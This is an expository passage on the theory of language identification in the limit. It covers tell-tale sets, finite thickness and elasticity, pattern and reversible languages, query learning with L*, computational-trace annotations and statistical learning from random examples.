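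The sets of positive multiples of k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, have finite thickness, meaning that each number belongs to only finitely many of them. For example, 60 has twelve divisors, so it belongs to exactly twelve of these sets. In any class with finite thickness, a language L has a tell-tale set made up of any one string s of L and, for each proper subset of L in the class that contains s, one string of L which that subset lacks. This set is finite because only finitely many languages in the class contain s. Every proper subset of L in the class lacks either s or one of the added strings.

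A learner can identify a set of multiples by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. On the examples from the guessing game, 6, 18, 60, 14 and 1002, it guesses the multiples of 6 three times and then the even numbers twice. This class contains an endless shrinking chain, since the multiples of 2 contain the multiples of 4, which contain the multiples of 8, and so on. Such a chain doesn't prevent identification here, unlike an endless growing chain together with its union.

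Keith Wright introduced the second property, finite elasticity. A class has infinite elasticity if there are strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … in the class such that, for every n,

w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ all belong to Lₙ, but wₙ does not.

In such a class, a learner could forever keep guessing languages that fit all the examples so far, only for the next example to refute each guess. A class has finite elasticity if this cannot happen.

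Finite thickness implies finite elasticity, but not the other way round. The class of languages with exactly two strings has finite elasticity, because two different examples leave only one candidate. It does not have finite thickness, because each string belongs to infinitely many languages in the class.

If a class of languages has finite elasticity, every language in it has a tell-tale set. To prove this, suppose some language L in the class had none, and pick a string w₀ in L. Since {w₀} is not a tell-tale set, the class includes a language L₁ that contains w₀ and is a proper subset of L. Let w₁ be a string in L but not in L₁. Since {w₀, w₁} is not a tell-tale set either, the class includes another proper subset of L, L₂, that contains both strings, and L has a string w₂ that is not in L₂. Continuing in this way produces the infinite sequences of strings and languages that define infinite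 elasticity, which contradicts the assumption.

Wright also proved that if a class has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of up to k of its languages, for any fixed k. A learner can therefore identify sets such as "the multiples of 4 together with the multiples of 15". Without a fixed limit on the number of languages in a union, learning can fail. Lange and colleagues take the class of all single-string languages and add the language of all strings. Each string belongs to only two of these languages, so the class has finite thickness. But the unions of any finite number of them include every finite language and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem, the class of these unions cannot be learned.

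Neither property is necessary. The class of all finite languages is identifiable, but it has infinite elasticity because the teacher can always add one more string. Sato studies a much weaker property, M-finite thickness, which this class has. It requires that, for any nonempty finite set of strings, only finitely many languages in the class are minimal among those containing the set. Every language in the class that contains the set must also include one of these minimal languages. Superfinite classes have M-finite thickness too, so the property does not by itself make a class learnable. But in a class that has it, a computable learner succeeds whenever the tell-tale sets exist, which removes the gap between the two versions of Angluin's theorem.

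Small changes to a class can decide whether it is learnable. Angluin considered languages described by expressions that use only letters, concatenation and a repetition sign. If repetition means "one or more times", every string an expression describes has at least as many letters as the expression itself. Each string then belongs to only finitely many languages in the class, so the class is identifiable.

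If repetition means "zero or more times" (written *a*\* for the letter *a*), the class is not identifiable when the alphabet has at least two letters. The expressions *b*\**a*\**b*\*, *b*\**a*\**b*\**a*\**b*\* and so on each allow one more block of *a*s than the last. Their union is the set of all strings of *a*s and *b*s, which (*a*\**b*\*)\* also describes, so the class contains a growing chain of languages and its union. The class is identifiable when the alphabet has only one letter.

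### Pattern languages

Angluin's best-known identifiable class is the pattern languages. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as X*a*YX. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string, with the same replacement everywhere that variable occurs. For instance, replacing X with *ab* and Y with *abb* gives *abaabbab*. Any pattern with a variable describes an infinite language, so the only finite languages in the class are those with a single string, and the class is therefore not superfinite.

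The class of pattern languages has finite thickness, meaning that each string belongs to only finitely many of the languages. Variables cannot be replaced by the empty string, so a pattern is never longer than a string it produces, and only finitely many patterns are short enough to produce a given string. For example, the string *ab* belongs to exactly five pattern languages, those of *ab*, *a*X, X*b*, XY and X.

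Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen devised a simple learner for this class. It stores only its current guess. Its first guess is the first example, read as a pattern without variables. If a later example is shorter than the guess, that example becomes the new guess. If it is longer, the learner ignores it. If the lengths are equal, the learner compares the two position by position, keeping the symbols that agree and putting a variable where they differ. Two differing positions get the same variable if the guess has the same symbol in both and so does the example. For the target X*a*YX over the letters *a* and *b*, a run may go as follows.

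| Example | Length compared with the guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| *abaabbab* | (first example) | *abaabbab* |
| *baab* | shorter | *baab* |
| *babb* | equal | *ba*X*b* |
| *aabbaa* | longer | *ba*X*b* |
| *aaba* | equal | X*a*YX |

In the last step, the learner compares *ba*X*b* with *aaba*. The first and fourth positions both have *b* in the guess and *a* in the example, so the learner gives them the same variable. The third position has X in the guess and *b* in the example, so the learner gives it a different variable.

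The guess is now correct and will not change. No string of the language is shorter than the pattern, and the learner ignores longer ones, so only strings of length four matter. There are four of them, *aaaa*, *aaba*, *baab* and *babb*, and they form a tell-tale set. Even two of them, *aaba* and *baab*, are enough for this learner to find the pattern. Lange and colleagues report a formula for the smallest sufficient number of well-chosen examples when the pattern has k variables and the alphabet has s letters:

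⌊log_s(s + k − 1)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. A pattern with 1,000 variables needs ten examples over a two-letter alphabet, but only three over an alphabet of 26 letters, because more letters make it easier to tell the variables apart.

The fourth example in the table does not begin with *b*, so it contradicts the guess *ba*X*b*, but the learner keeps the guess. Allowing such contradictions greatly reduces the computation needed. Angluin's original learner always guessed a pattern that fits every example, and it cannot run efficiently unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). The Lange–Wiehagen learner's running time is proportional to the length of the strings it compares.

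As with repetition, allowing empty replacements changes the result. Whether the resulting class is identifiable was an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not identifiable for several alphabet sizes.

### Reversible languages

In 1982 Angluin described another family of identifiable classes, the reversible languages. These are regular languages that restrict how strings with a common ending can differ. In the simplest kind, the zero-reversible languages, if two beginnings can be completed by the same ending to form strings in the language, then every ending that completes one also completes the other.

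Suppose the examples are "could be taking", "will be taking" and "will have been taking". "Could" and "will" can both come before "be taking", so every zero-reversible language that contains these examples also contains "could have been taking". The learner guesses the smallest zero-reversible language that contains all the examples. It succeeds because every language in the class is the smallest one that contains some finite set of its own strings, and that set is a tell-tale set.

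For English, this rule admits too many sentences. In "they take" and "they will take", the beginnings "they" and "they will" share the ending "take". Since "will take" can also follow "they", the rule lets it follow "they will", which adds "they will will take" to the language. In k-reversible languages, the rule applies only to beginnings whose last k words agree. With k = 1, "they" and "they will" end in different words, so the rule no longer adds the ungrammatical sentence.

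For each fixed k, the class of k-reversible languages is identifiable, and Angluin's algorithm runs in time that grows with the cube of the input's size. However, the learner has to know k in advance. Every finite language is k-reversible for some k, because the defining rule never applies when k is greater than the length of the language's longest string. The language of all strings is k-reversible for every k. The union of the classes over all k is therefore superfinite, so no learner can identify it.

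In *Learning Syntax by Automata Induction* (1987), Robert Berwick and Samuel Pilato applied this kind of inference to the order of English auxiliary verbs, as in "will have been taking", and to the order of articles and adjectives before a noun, as in "the very old big deer". Their method learned both orders from positive examples in a feasible amount of computing time.

### Guessing a smallest language

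The learners for finite languages, multiples and reversible languages all guess a smallest language that fits the examples and keep it until an example contradicts it. Linguists have proposed a similar strategy for children, called the Subset Principle. Learning theorists call a learner conservative if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts that guess. A conservative learner that identifies a class never overgeneralizes on it, because no example would contradict an overly large guess and the learner would keep it forever.

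A learner can fail even if it always guesses a smallest language that fits the examples. In the class of sets that lack one number, the examples 1, 2 and 3 leave infinitely many candidates, none smaller than another. A learner might guess that the missing number is twice the largest number seen so far, and change its guess only when that number appears. Each guess fits the examples, and no smaller language in the class fits them. But if the target lacks 40 and the other numbers arrive in order, the learner guesses 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on, and never 40. The learner also needs an order of preference that eventually leads it to try every candidate.

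A computable learner may be unable to find a smallest language, because doing so can require solving a problem that no program can solve. Lange and colleagues give a class that a computable learner can identify only by sometimes overgeneralizing. For each program k, the class again contains the language Bₖ of k *a*s followed by any number of *b*s. If program k halts after s steps on input k, the class also contains, for every m from 1 to s, the language of k *a*s followed by at most m *b*s. If the program runs forever, the class contains none of these smaller languages.

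An ordinary learner can read k from the first example and run program k while the examples arrive. It guesses Bₖ until the program halts, if it ever does. The learner can then list all the finite candidates, and it switches to the smallest that fits the examples. Bₖ may have been too large, and the learner abandons it even though no example has contradicted it.

A conservative learner cannot do this. If a computable one identified the class, it would provide a way to decide whether program k halts:

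1. Present the strings with no *b*s, one *b*, two *b*s and so on to the learner, and run program k at the same time.
2. Stop if the program halts. Otherwise wait until the learner, having seen strings with up to m *b*s for some m of at least 1, guesses a language that contains all of these and also a string with more. If the program runs forever, this must happen, because the target is then Bₖ.
3. Run the program until it has completed m steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will.

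The last step is sound because, if the program halted after more than m steps, the language with at most m *b*s would belong to the class. The learner would have overgeneralized on that language and could never recover. Since no program can decide the halting problem, no such learner exists. The class has finite thickness, so finite thickness alone does not guarantee success for conservative learners. It does guarantee success if a program can also compute the full list of languages that contain any given string, as one can for the pattern languages.

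What a computable learner can achieve depends on how much a program can compute about the tell-tale sets. Lange and colleagues describe three cases.

| Tell-tale sets | What a computable learner can do |
|---|---|
| They exist | Guess correctly from some point on, though it may keep changing its name for the language |
| A program prints each set | Settle on one correct name |
| A program prints each set and then stops | Settle on one correct name without ever overgeneralizing |

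In the last case, the program stops when the set is complete, so the learner can determine when it is safe to guess the language. A conservative learner can identify some classes only if some of its intermediate guesses are languages outside the class.

### Learners that make several guesses

Tell-tale sets also explain what a learner gains from making several guesses at once. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* proves that a learner with k guesses at each step can identify a class if and only if the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. The "if" direction is easy, since the learner can run a one-guess learner for each of the k classes and report all their guesses.

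The other direction uses tell-tale sets in layers. For two guesses, each language L must have a finite set T such that every smaller language in the class either lacks some string of T or has an ordinary tell-tale set. The learner makes its first guess by Angluin's method, using the sets T. If that guess is too large, the target is one of the smaller languages that contain T. These all have ordinary tell-tale sets, so the learner can make its second guess by running Angluin's method on them.

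The class made up of the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them satisfies this condition. The full set has no ordinary tell-tale set, but each of the others does. A learner can always make the full set one of its two guesses and use the other to guess the set that lacks only the smallest number that has not yet appeared.

If the class also includes every set that lacks exactly two numbers, the set without 40 no longer has a tell-tale set, because any finite part of it also lies in a smaller set that lacks 40 and some other number. The same is true of every set that lacks one number, so the learner now needs three guesses instead of two, one for each possible count of missing numbers. In general, if up to k numbers may be missing, the learner needs k + 1 guesses. If the count of missing numbers can be any finite value, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

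In ordinary classification, where a learner predicts yes-or-no labels from labelled examples, allowing k guesses instead of one does not make more classes learnable. The learner can test its k candidates on further labelled examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. With positive examples alone, that test would not rule out a candidate that contains the target language plus extra strings.

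## What negative examples, questions and records of computation add

A text can never show that a guess is wrong if the guess contains the whole target language plus extra strings. All the failures described so far come from this. A learner can do better if it also receives strings labelled as outside the language, answers to its own questions, or a record of how a machine processed each string.

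### How a negative label refutes a large guess

A simple learner can identify the class of L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞ from an informant, although the waiting teacher defeats every learner that has only a text. Here Lₙ contains the strings of one to n *a*s, and L∞ contains all strings of *a*s. The learner guesses L∞ until a nonempty string is labelled "outside", which never happens if the target is L∞. If the target is L₃, the informant must eventually label *aaaa* or a longer string as outside. If that string has six *a*s, for example, only L₁ to L₅ remain, and the learner guesses the one whose longest string is the longest labelled "inside" so far.

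The locking argument also fails with an informant. A learner that identifies L∞ from an informant still has a locking sequence on L∞, but the lock holds only while the labels agree with L∞. An informant for some Lₙ can begin with the same sequence, but it must later label a string of more than n *a*s as outside Lₙ, and the learner can then change its guess.

One negative label can be enough to make a superfinite class learnable. Suppose the candidates are L∞ and every finite set of strings of *a*s. Once a string is labelled "outside", the learner knows that the target is finite and can record the strings labelled "inside".

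The regular languages need more negative labels than this, but identification by enumeration works for them and for all the primitive recursive languages. A computer can list testers for all these languages because each tester's code is enough to show that it always halts.

### Why a computable learner fails on the recursive languages

For other programs, it may be impossible to tell from the code whether they always halt, so enumeration does not extend to the recursive languages. The following argument shows that every other computable method also fails on this class.

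Suppose a computable learner φ identifies every recursive language from an informant. Number all the strings and label them in order as follows, starting with no labels:

1. Note φ's guess on the labels chosen so far.
2. Run φ on two continuations, one that labels every later string as inside and one that labels every later string as outside. Both continuations describe recursive languages, and the two languages differ, so φ must eventually change its guess on at least one of them.
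3. Find a step at which this happens, keep the labels up to that step, and go back to the start.

The resulting labels describe a language on which φ changes its guess infinitely often. φ therefore fails on this language, which is recursive because a program can decide whether a string belongs to it by running the construction until it labels that string.

The argument requires φ to be computable, because the program that labels the strings has to run φ. Otherwise the language may not be recursive, and φ's failure on it proves nothing. The argument also doesn't apply to the primitive recursive languages. The search in step 3 always ends, but nobody can bound its length in advance, so the resulting language need not be primitive recursive.

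### Pairs in which only one string belongs

An informant eventually labels every string. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker kind of negative evidence. The learner sees pairs of strings and is told that exactly one string in each pair belongs to the target language, but not which one. Every string in the target must appear in some pair, but not every string outside it has to. People who label data sometimes produce such pairs, for instance when they mark two items as belonging to different groups.

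Pairing each positive example with a negative one does not make the growing chain learnable. If the alphabet also contains the letter *b*, the teacher can pair every string of *a*s with the string *b*, which lies outside every language in the chain. The pairs {*a*, *b*}, {*aa*, *b*}, {*aaa*, *b*} give the learner no more information than the strings of *a*s alone, so the waiting teacher wins as before. To rule out L∞ when the target is L₃, the learner needs a negative example that belongs to L∞.

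Hiding which string belongs can also make an easy problem impossible. With a text, one example is enough to tell the even numbers from the odd numbers. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on are correct for both, so no learner can tell which is the target. Li and colleagues give the exact condition for classes in which no language is empty or contains every string. A learner can identify such a class from pairs if and only if

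- it can identify the class from text, and
- any two languages in the class, neither of which contains the other, share at least one string and together include every string.

The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 fail the second requirement because some numbers, such as 1 and 5, are in neither. A teacher can pair 6 with 1 and 2 with 3, and keep giving pairs that are correct for both sets.

When some of the data are wrong, however, pairs can be better than a text. Suppose each set in the class contains every positive whole number except one, and a text may include a single wrong example. Then 1, 2, 3, … is a permitted text for every set, since its only error is the missing number, so no learner can succeed. With pairs, every correct pair for the set without 40 must include 40, so two correct pairs such as {3, 40} and {17, 40} are enough to identify the missing number. If some pairs are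 wrong, the learner can pick the number that the fewest pairs omit. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner does not know how many.

For other classes, tolerating errors requires stricter conditions. If up to k pairs may be wrong, two languages that do not contain each other must share at least 2k + 1 strings, and each smaller language must lack at least 2k + 1 strings of a tell-tale set. The factor of two arises because the teacher can choose pairs so that half of the discrepancies count as errors under one candidate and half under the other. If the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, even as slowly as log log n after n pairs, the teacher can make any two languages indistinguishable.

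### Asking instead of waiting

Learners with a text or an informant cannot choose which examples they receive. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyses learners that can ask questions. In a membership query, the learner names a string and the teacher says whether it belongs to the target language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a language, and the teacher either confirms that it is the target or returns a counterexample, a string that belongs to only one of the two languages.

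A learner can build its own informant by making a membership query about each string in turn, so it can identify in the limit whatever an informant would allow. It may never be certain of its answer, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of replies. Equivalence queries can provide certainty. If the learner proposes L∞ when the target is L₃, the teacher must reject it and return a counterexample such as *aaaa*. A learner that proposes the languages on a list one by one eventually reaches the target, and it stops when the teacher answers "yes". Angluin calls this exact identification, which requires the learner to always halt with a single, correct answer.

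But going through a list can take far too long. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L\*, a much faster method for regular languages. In the smallest automaton for a language, two beginnings of strings lead to the same state exactly when the same endings complete them to strings of the language. The learner therefore looks for endings that complete one beginning but not another.

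Let the target be the strings of *a*s and *b*s in which the number of *a*s is divisible by three. Its smallest automaton has three states, which count the *a*s and return to the start at every third one. A run of L\* may go as follows:

1. The learner asks about the empty string, *a* and *b*. The empty string and *b* belong to the target, but *a* does not, so *a* must lead to a new state. The learner then asks about *aa* and *ab*. Neither belongs, so for now both seem to lead to the same state as *a*.
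2. The learner proposes an automaton with two states, which accepts a string only if it contains no *a*. The teacher rejects it and returns the counterexample *aaa*.
3. The learner adds *aa* and *aaa* to its list of beginnings and asks about their one-letter extensions. It had treated *a* and *aa* as the same, but another *a* turns them into *aa*, which is outside, and *aaa*, which is inside. So the ending *a* tells them apart, and the learner now tries that ending on every beginning.

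The learner's table then looks like this.

| Beginning | Does it belong? | Does it belong with *a* added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | 0 |
| *a* | No | No | 1 |
| *aa* | No | Yes | 2 |
| *aaa* | Yes | No | 0 |
| *b* | Yes | No | 0 |
| *ab* | No | No | 1 |
| *aab* | No | Yes | 2 |
| *aaaa* | No | No | 1 |
| *aaab* | Yes | No | 0 |

The answers form three different patterns, so the learner proposes an automaton with three states. It reads the transitions from the table. For example, *aa* and *aab* both lead to state 2, so the letter *b* keeps the automaton in state 2. The teacher confirms the proposal. The learner has asked about 14 strings and proposed two automata.

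After each rejected proposal, the learner distinguishes at least one more state, so if the smallest automaton has n states, the learner makes at most n proposals. Its running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

### How much the counterexamples matter

L\* would lose this speed if the teacher answered equivalence queries with only yes or no. Angluin shows this with languages that each contain a single string of n bits, which works like a password. An automaton with n + 2 states can recognize such a language. Each membership query tests one password and each rejected proposal rules out at most one, so an unhelpful teacher can force the learner to ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For a password of 30 bits, that is more than a billion questions about an automaton with 32 states. With counterexamples, the learner needs only one question, because it can propose the empty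 language and the only possible counterexample is the password.

Which questions help depends on the class of languages. For the pattern languages, a learner can manage with yes-or-no answers to superset queries, which ask whether a proposed language contains the whole target. The learner first asks about X, XY, XYZ and so on to find the pattern's length, then tests each position for each letter, and finally tests which positions share a variable. For the pattern X*a*YX over two letters, this takes at most 19 questions. Angluin proves that membership and equivalence queries, even combined, require exponentially many questions in the worst case, and that this remains true if the learner may also ask whether its proposal lies entirely inside the target. If a proposal fails to contain the target, a text will eventually present a string outside the proposal, but a superset query lets the learner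 find this out immediately.

Real teachers may find equivalence queries hard to answer, because an expert who can classify individual cases may be unable to judge a complete set of rules. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposal on randomly drawn labelled examples and accept it if it passes enough of them. The final answer is then probably close to the target, but not certain to equal it. Membership queries also have practical problems. For example, a program that learns to recognize tumours would have to produce artificial X-rays with exactly the features each query tests.

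*Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen et al., 2026) treats language models as useful but fallible teachers. Its method estimates how often the teacher is wrong and needs substantially fewer membership queries in practice, but its convergence proof still assumes perfect answers to equivalence queries.

### Finding the smallest automaton for given data

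A learner that cannot ask questions has to work with whatever strings it has, each labelled as inside or outside the language. Some automaton always fits the labels, since it can store the positive examples. A smallest such automaton is the natural choice, because it has to generalize, but it is hard to find. Gold (1978), in *Complexity of automaton identification from given data*, studied the problem of deciding whether any automaton with at most n states agrees with a given set of labelled strings. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that its solutions are quick to check and it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an automaton whose size is within a fixed polynomial of the smallest size.

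L\* avoids this difficulty because it can ask for the strings it needs. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes samples that make the task easy even when the learner can't ask for strings. Such a sample contains, for each state, a string that leads to it, along with the one-letter extensions of these strings and endings that distinguish the states. The L\* table is built from the same parts. An efficient learner can find the right language from any correctly labelled data that include such a sample. The hard cases of Gold's problem are those where some of these strings are missing and the learner has to work out which beginnings might lead to the same state.

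### Recording every step of a machine

In the models so far, the learner sees strings and perhaps labels, but not how anyone decided that a string belongs to the language. Real training data often include such information, as when programmers comment their code or mathematicians write out the steps of a proof. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, were early to add observations of computation to Gold's framework, for learners that identify computable functions instead of languages. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, applied the idea to languages. Their learner receives only positive examples, but each comes with a computational trace, a record of the steps by which some fixed machine accepted the string.

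For a finite automaton, the trace lists the states that the machine passes through. In the example with three states, the string *abaa* has the trace 0, 1, 1, 2, 0. This shows the learner that *a* leads from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 0, and that *b* leaves state 1 unchanged. The learner records every transition it sees and guesses the automaton made up of those transitions. The machine has only finitely many transitions, and each one that helps to accept some string eventually appears in a trace, so the guess is correct after finitely many steps. Even if the target language is infinite, the learner only has to collect a finite set of transitions, much as the record-keeping learner collects the strings of a finite language.

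The waiting teacher's strategy fails here. To lead the learner from L₁ to L₂ to L₃ and so on forever, the teacher would have to supply traces with ever more states, and no finite automaton for L∞ could produce them all.

Peng and colleagues prove that perfect traces make every language that a Turing machine can recognize identifiable. A Turing machine is a general model of a computer with an unlimited memory tape, and its trace includes the contents of the tape at each step. No computable learner can identify all of these languages, called the recursively enumerable languages, even from an informant. A trace can be more useful than a full set of labels because labels show only the result of each computation, while the steps in a trace gradually reveal the machine's program, which is a finite table of rules.

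The learner needs a very detailed record of the computation, which can be much longer than the string itself. Peng and colleagues also consider incomplete traces that an adversary has partly falsified, and work out how much error the learner can tolerate at different levels of Chomsky's hierarchy.

### Which symbols can come next

A less detailed annotation leaves out the machine's internal states. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) annotate each prefix of a positive example with whether it is itself in the language and which symbols can follow it in some string of the language.

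If the target is L₃, the annotation of *aaa* shows that no further *a* can follow, which is enough to rule out L∞. The learner still receives only positive examples, but the annotations contain negative evidence, because marking a symbol as impossible rules out every string that continues with it.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that these labels make the automata with at most n states identifiable. A text without labels would also be enough for identification in the limit, because there are only finitely many such automata over a given alphabet. With labels, the learner can also be certain of its answer. Every wrong candidate differs from the target on some labelled example, so after finitely many examples only one language remains and the learner can announce it.

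Some rules become learnable from a single example. Suppose the target consists of the four-bit strings whose second bit is 1 and whose fourth is 0. The labels on the example 0110 show that the second bit cannot be 0 and the fourth cannot be 1, while the first and third can be either, which is the whole rule. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the strings.

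For automata in general, however, the computation remains hard. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) prove this in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* by constructing languages in which almost all the labels are useless. They start with an automaton A that accepts only strings of N bits and build a new language of strings with N + 1 bits. The new language contains every such string that ends in 1, but one that ends in 0 only if A accepts its first N bits.

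Either bit can always come next during the first N bits, so those labels carry no information about A. The only informative label is the one for whether 0 can come last, which is the same as whether A accepts the first N bits. An efficient learner for the annotated strings could therefore learn A from ordinary labelled examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had already shown that learning A this way would be as hard as breaking certain cryptographic systems, including RSA.

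The result doesn't depend on how the learner represents its guess, so it also applies to neural networks trained to predict these labels. It overturned the claim in a 2023 workshop paper by the same three researchers that learning from such labels was feasible in polynomial time.

### A few symbols are enough

Both kinds of annotation can require many different symbols. A record of states needs more symbols as the automata grow. A label for the possible next symbols consists of k + 1 yes-or-no answers for an alphabet of k letters, so with 26 letters there are about 134 million possible labels at each position. In July 2026, Moses Charikar, Jon Kleinberg and Chirag Pabbaraju showed in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* that k + 1 symbols are enough, or 27 for 26 letters. Their theorem covers every countable class of nonempty languages, whether or not any machine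 recognizes them.

The scheme replaces the labels with a single count. For each beginning of a string, including the empty one, the annotation gives the number of letters that can come next, plus 1 if the beginning itself belongs to the language. With the one-letter alphabet, the scheme gives L₃ and L∞ these annotations.

| String | Annotation if the target is L₃ | Annotation if the target is L∞ |
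|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| *aa* | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| *aaa* | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |

The string *aaa* belongs to both languages, but its last symbol shows which one is the target.

Although a count contains less information than the full set of labels, two differences cannot cancel out in the count if one language contains the other. Let L be a proper subset of L′. Whatever can follow a beginning in L can also follow it in L′, so the count for L is never higher. Take a string z in L′ but not in L. If z is the beginning of some longer string of L, the count at z is lower for L because z itself belongs only to L′. Otherwise, follow z letter by letter to the last point from which a string of L can still be completed. The next letter of z is possible there in L′ but not in L, so the count is lower for L. In both cases, some string of L passes through the point where the counts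 differ, and its annotation rules out L′.

Simpler annotations work for some classes but not all. Suppose each symbol in a string is annotated only with whether the string up to that point belongs to the language. A learner can then identify the class of all languages that lack only finitely many strings, which no learner can identify from a plain text with any fixed number of guesses. Every missing string is the beginning of some longer string in the language, and the longer string's annotations show that the shorter one is missing.

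But suppose Lₙ contains the strings of 0s and 1s that do not start with n 1s, and the class also includes the language of all strings. Every beginning of a string in one of these languages is also in that language, so the annotation is always "yes" and the waiting teacher wins. Counting the letters that can come next solves the problem. In L₂, for example, only a 0 can follow an initial 1, whereas in the language of all strings either letter can.

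### Tell-tale sets for annotated strings

The July 2026 work also determines exactly when a given annotation scheme is enough, whatever symbols it uses. Write trace_L(x) for the annotation that x receives when the target is L. A learner can identify a countable class C from annotated positive examples if and only if every L in C has a finite subset T such that

for every L′ in C with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L, some x in L′ has trace_L′(x) ≠ trace_L(x).

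Under Angluin's original condition, no smaller language in the class may contain T. The new condition allows a smaller language to contain T, provided the annotations eventually distinguish that language from L. The learner works like Angluin's, but it also rejects any language whose annotations do not match those it has seen. With the k + 1 symbols described above, the annotations distinguish every such pair, so the learner does not need tell-tale sets. It can guess the first language on its list that fits the examples and their annotations, as an enumerating learner does with an informant.

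Annotations must differ in more places if they may contain errors. If up to ℓ symbols in each annotation may be wrong, and the learner knows ℓ, errors can make two annotations identical when they differ in 2ℓ places or fewer. To prevent this, each symbol can reflect what can happen over the next 2ℓ + 1 letters, so that one difference between two languages also appears in the symbols before it. This works for languages that contain at least one string of length 2ℓ or more, but the number of symbols grows quickly. For a two-letter alphabet, the construction uses 3 symbols without errors and 64 if each annotation may contain one error.

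Without errors, two symbols are enough for any countable class of infinite regular languages. The annotator takes the languages in list order and represents each by an automaton with enough states. For every earlier language that properly contains the new one, the annotator reserves a state of the new automaton and gives that state the opposite symbol to the one the earlier automaton has at the same point in some string. This is enough for an enumerating learner, because only languages listed before the target can keep it from reaching the target. One symbol would not be enough, because an annotation that is the same everywhere adds no information to a text.

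### Knowing the code in advance

Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, reduce the annotation further, to one mark in either of two colours at the end of each string. Two colours are enough for every countable class of infinite languages, and a third handles finite ones. For each pair of languages in which one properly contains the other, their simplest construction picks a string of the smaller language, longer than any picked before. It colours that string red if the target is the smaller language and blue if it is the larger. All other strings are blue.

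One class contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. For this class, such a scheme could colour 41 red if the target lacks 40, 42 red if it lacks 41, and so on. The learner guesses the full set until a red number appears, and then guesses that the number before it is missing. The colour is a code that works because the annotator and the learner agreed on it beforehand, and it has nothing to do with the number 41 itself.

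All the positive results on traces assume that someone has chosen an informative annotation scheme before the examples begin, and that the learner knows what annotations each candidate language would produce. A scheme that uses k + 1 symbols depends only on the target language, and its symbols describe real features of that language. The red and blue marks just described require more, because they depend on the whole class, so adding a candidate can change the annotations of the others. Charikar and colleagues prove that one fixed assignment of two colours works for every countable class of infinite languages, but that no explicit rule, in a broad mathematical sense of "explicit", can define such an assignment with any finite number of colours.

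Commented code and written-out reasoning motivated this research, but the theorems do not show that the comments people write satisfy the condition. A comment helps prevent overgeneralization only if it would differ if the target were a larger language. If the annotations are the same for a language and for the smaller languages inside it, the learner again needs Angluin's tell-tale sets.

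## When the examples are not chosen by an adversary

Both proofs of Gold's theorem rely on a teacher who can present the examples in any order, including an order designed to defeat a particular learner. Few real data sources work this way. A learner may be able to exploit the restrictions on a more limited source, but only if it knows enough about them.

### Texts that follow a rule

Gold found one restriction that removes the barrier. If a primitive recursive rule determines the nth example in the text for every n, and the learner may answer with a generator, then one computable learner can identify every recursively enumerable language.

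This learner looks for the rule that generates the text instead of the language. It applies identification by enumeration to a list of all the primitive recursive rules, picking the first one that would have produced the examples so far in the same order. A rule that produces a different sequence is rejected once it differs from the text, so the learner eventually settles on a rule that reproduces the entire text. A program that runs this rule and prints the results is a correct generator for the target language.

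For example, suppose the text is 6, 18, 6, 18 and so on. Both numbers are multiples of 6, but the learner rejects the rule that lists the multiples of 6 in order, because that rule gives 12 as its second example. The information in the order of the examples takes the place of an informant's negative labels.

Every nonempty recursively enumerable language has a text generated by a primitive recursive rule. Given a program that lists the language, the rule can find the nth example by running the program for n steps, and repeat a known string if no new one has appeared.

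The exception is narrow. Gold's negative theorem applies again if any computable rule may produce the text, because a program can carry out the waiting teacher's strategy. Where the exception does hold, the successful learner eventually predicts every later example exactly, which nobody could do for something like speech. Most later work has assumed a source that is partly random.

### When absence counts as evidence

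Feldman, Gips and colleagues pointed out in *Grammatical Complexity and Inference* (1969) that Gold's negative results depend on specially constructed "pathological" sequences. They suggested that a learner could use the frequencies of strings to judge the significance of missing strings. Linguists call such information indirect negative evidence.

Suppose each example is an independent random draw. The candidates are again L₁, L₂, L₃, …, a growing chain of sets of strings of *a*s, and their union, L∞. If the target is L∞ and the string of k *a*s has probability 2⁻ᵏ, one draw has at most eight *a*s with probability 255/256. The chance that all of 1,000 draws have at most eight is (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. So a learner that has seen 1,000 examples, none longer than eight *a*s, has fairly strong evidence against L∞.

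But if all the strings longer than eight *a*s together have a probability of one in a million, the same chance is about 99.9 percent, and the learner can infer almost nothing from their absence. The learner would need about 3.9 million examples to bring the chance down to 2 percent.

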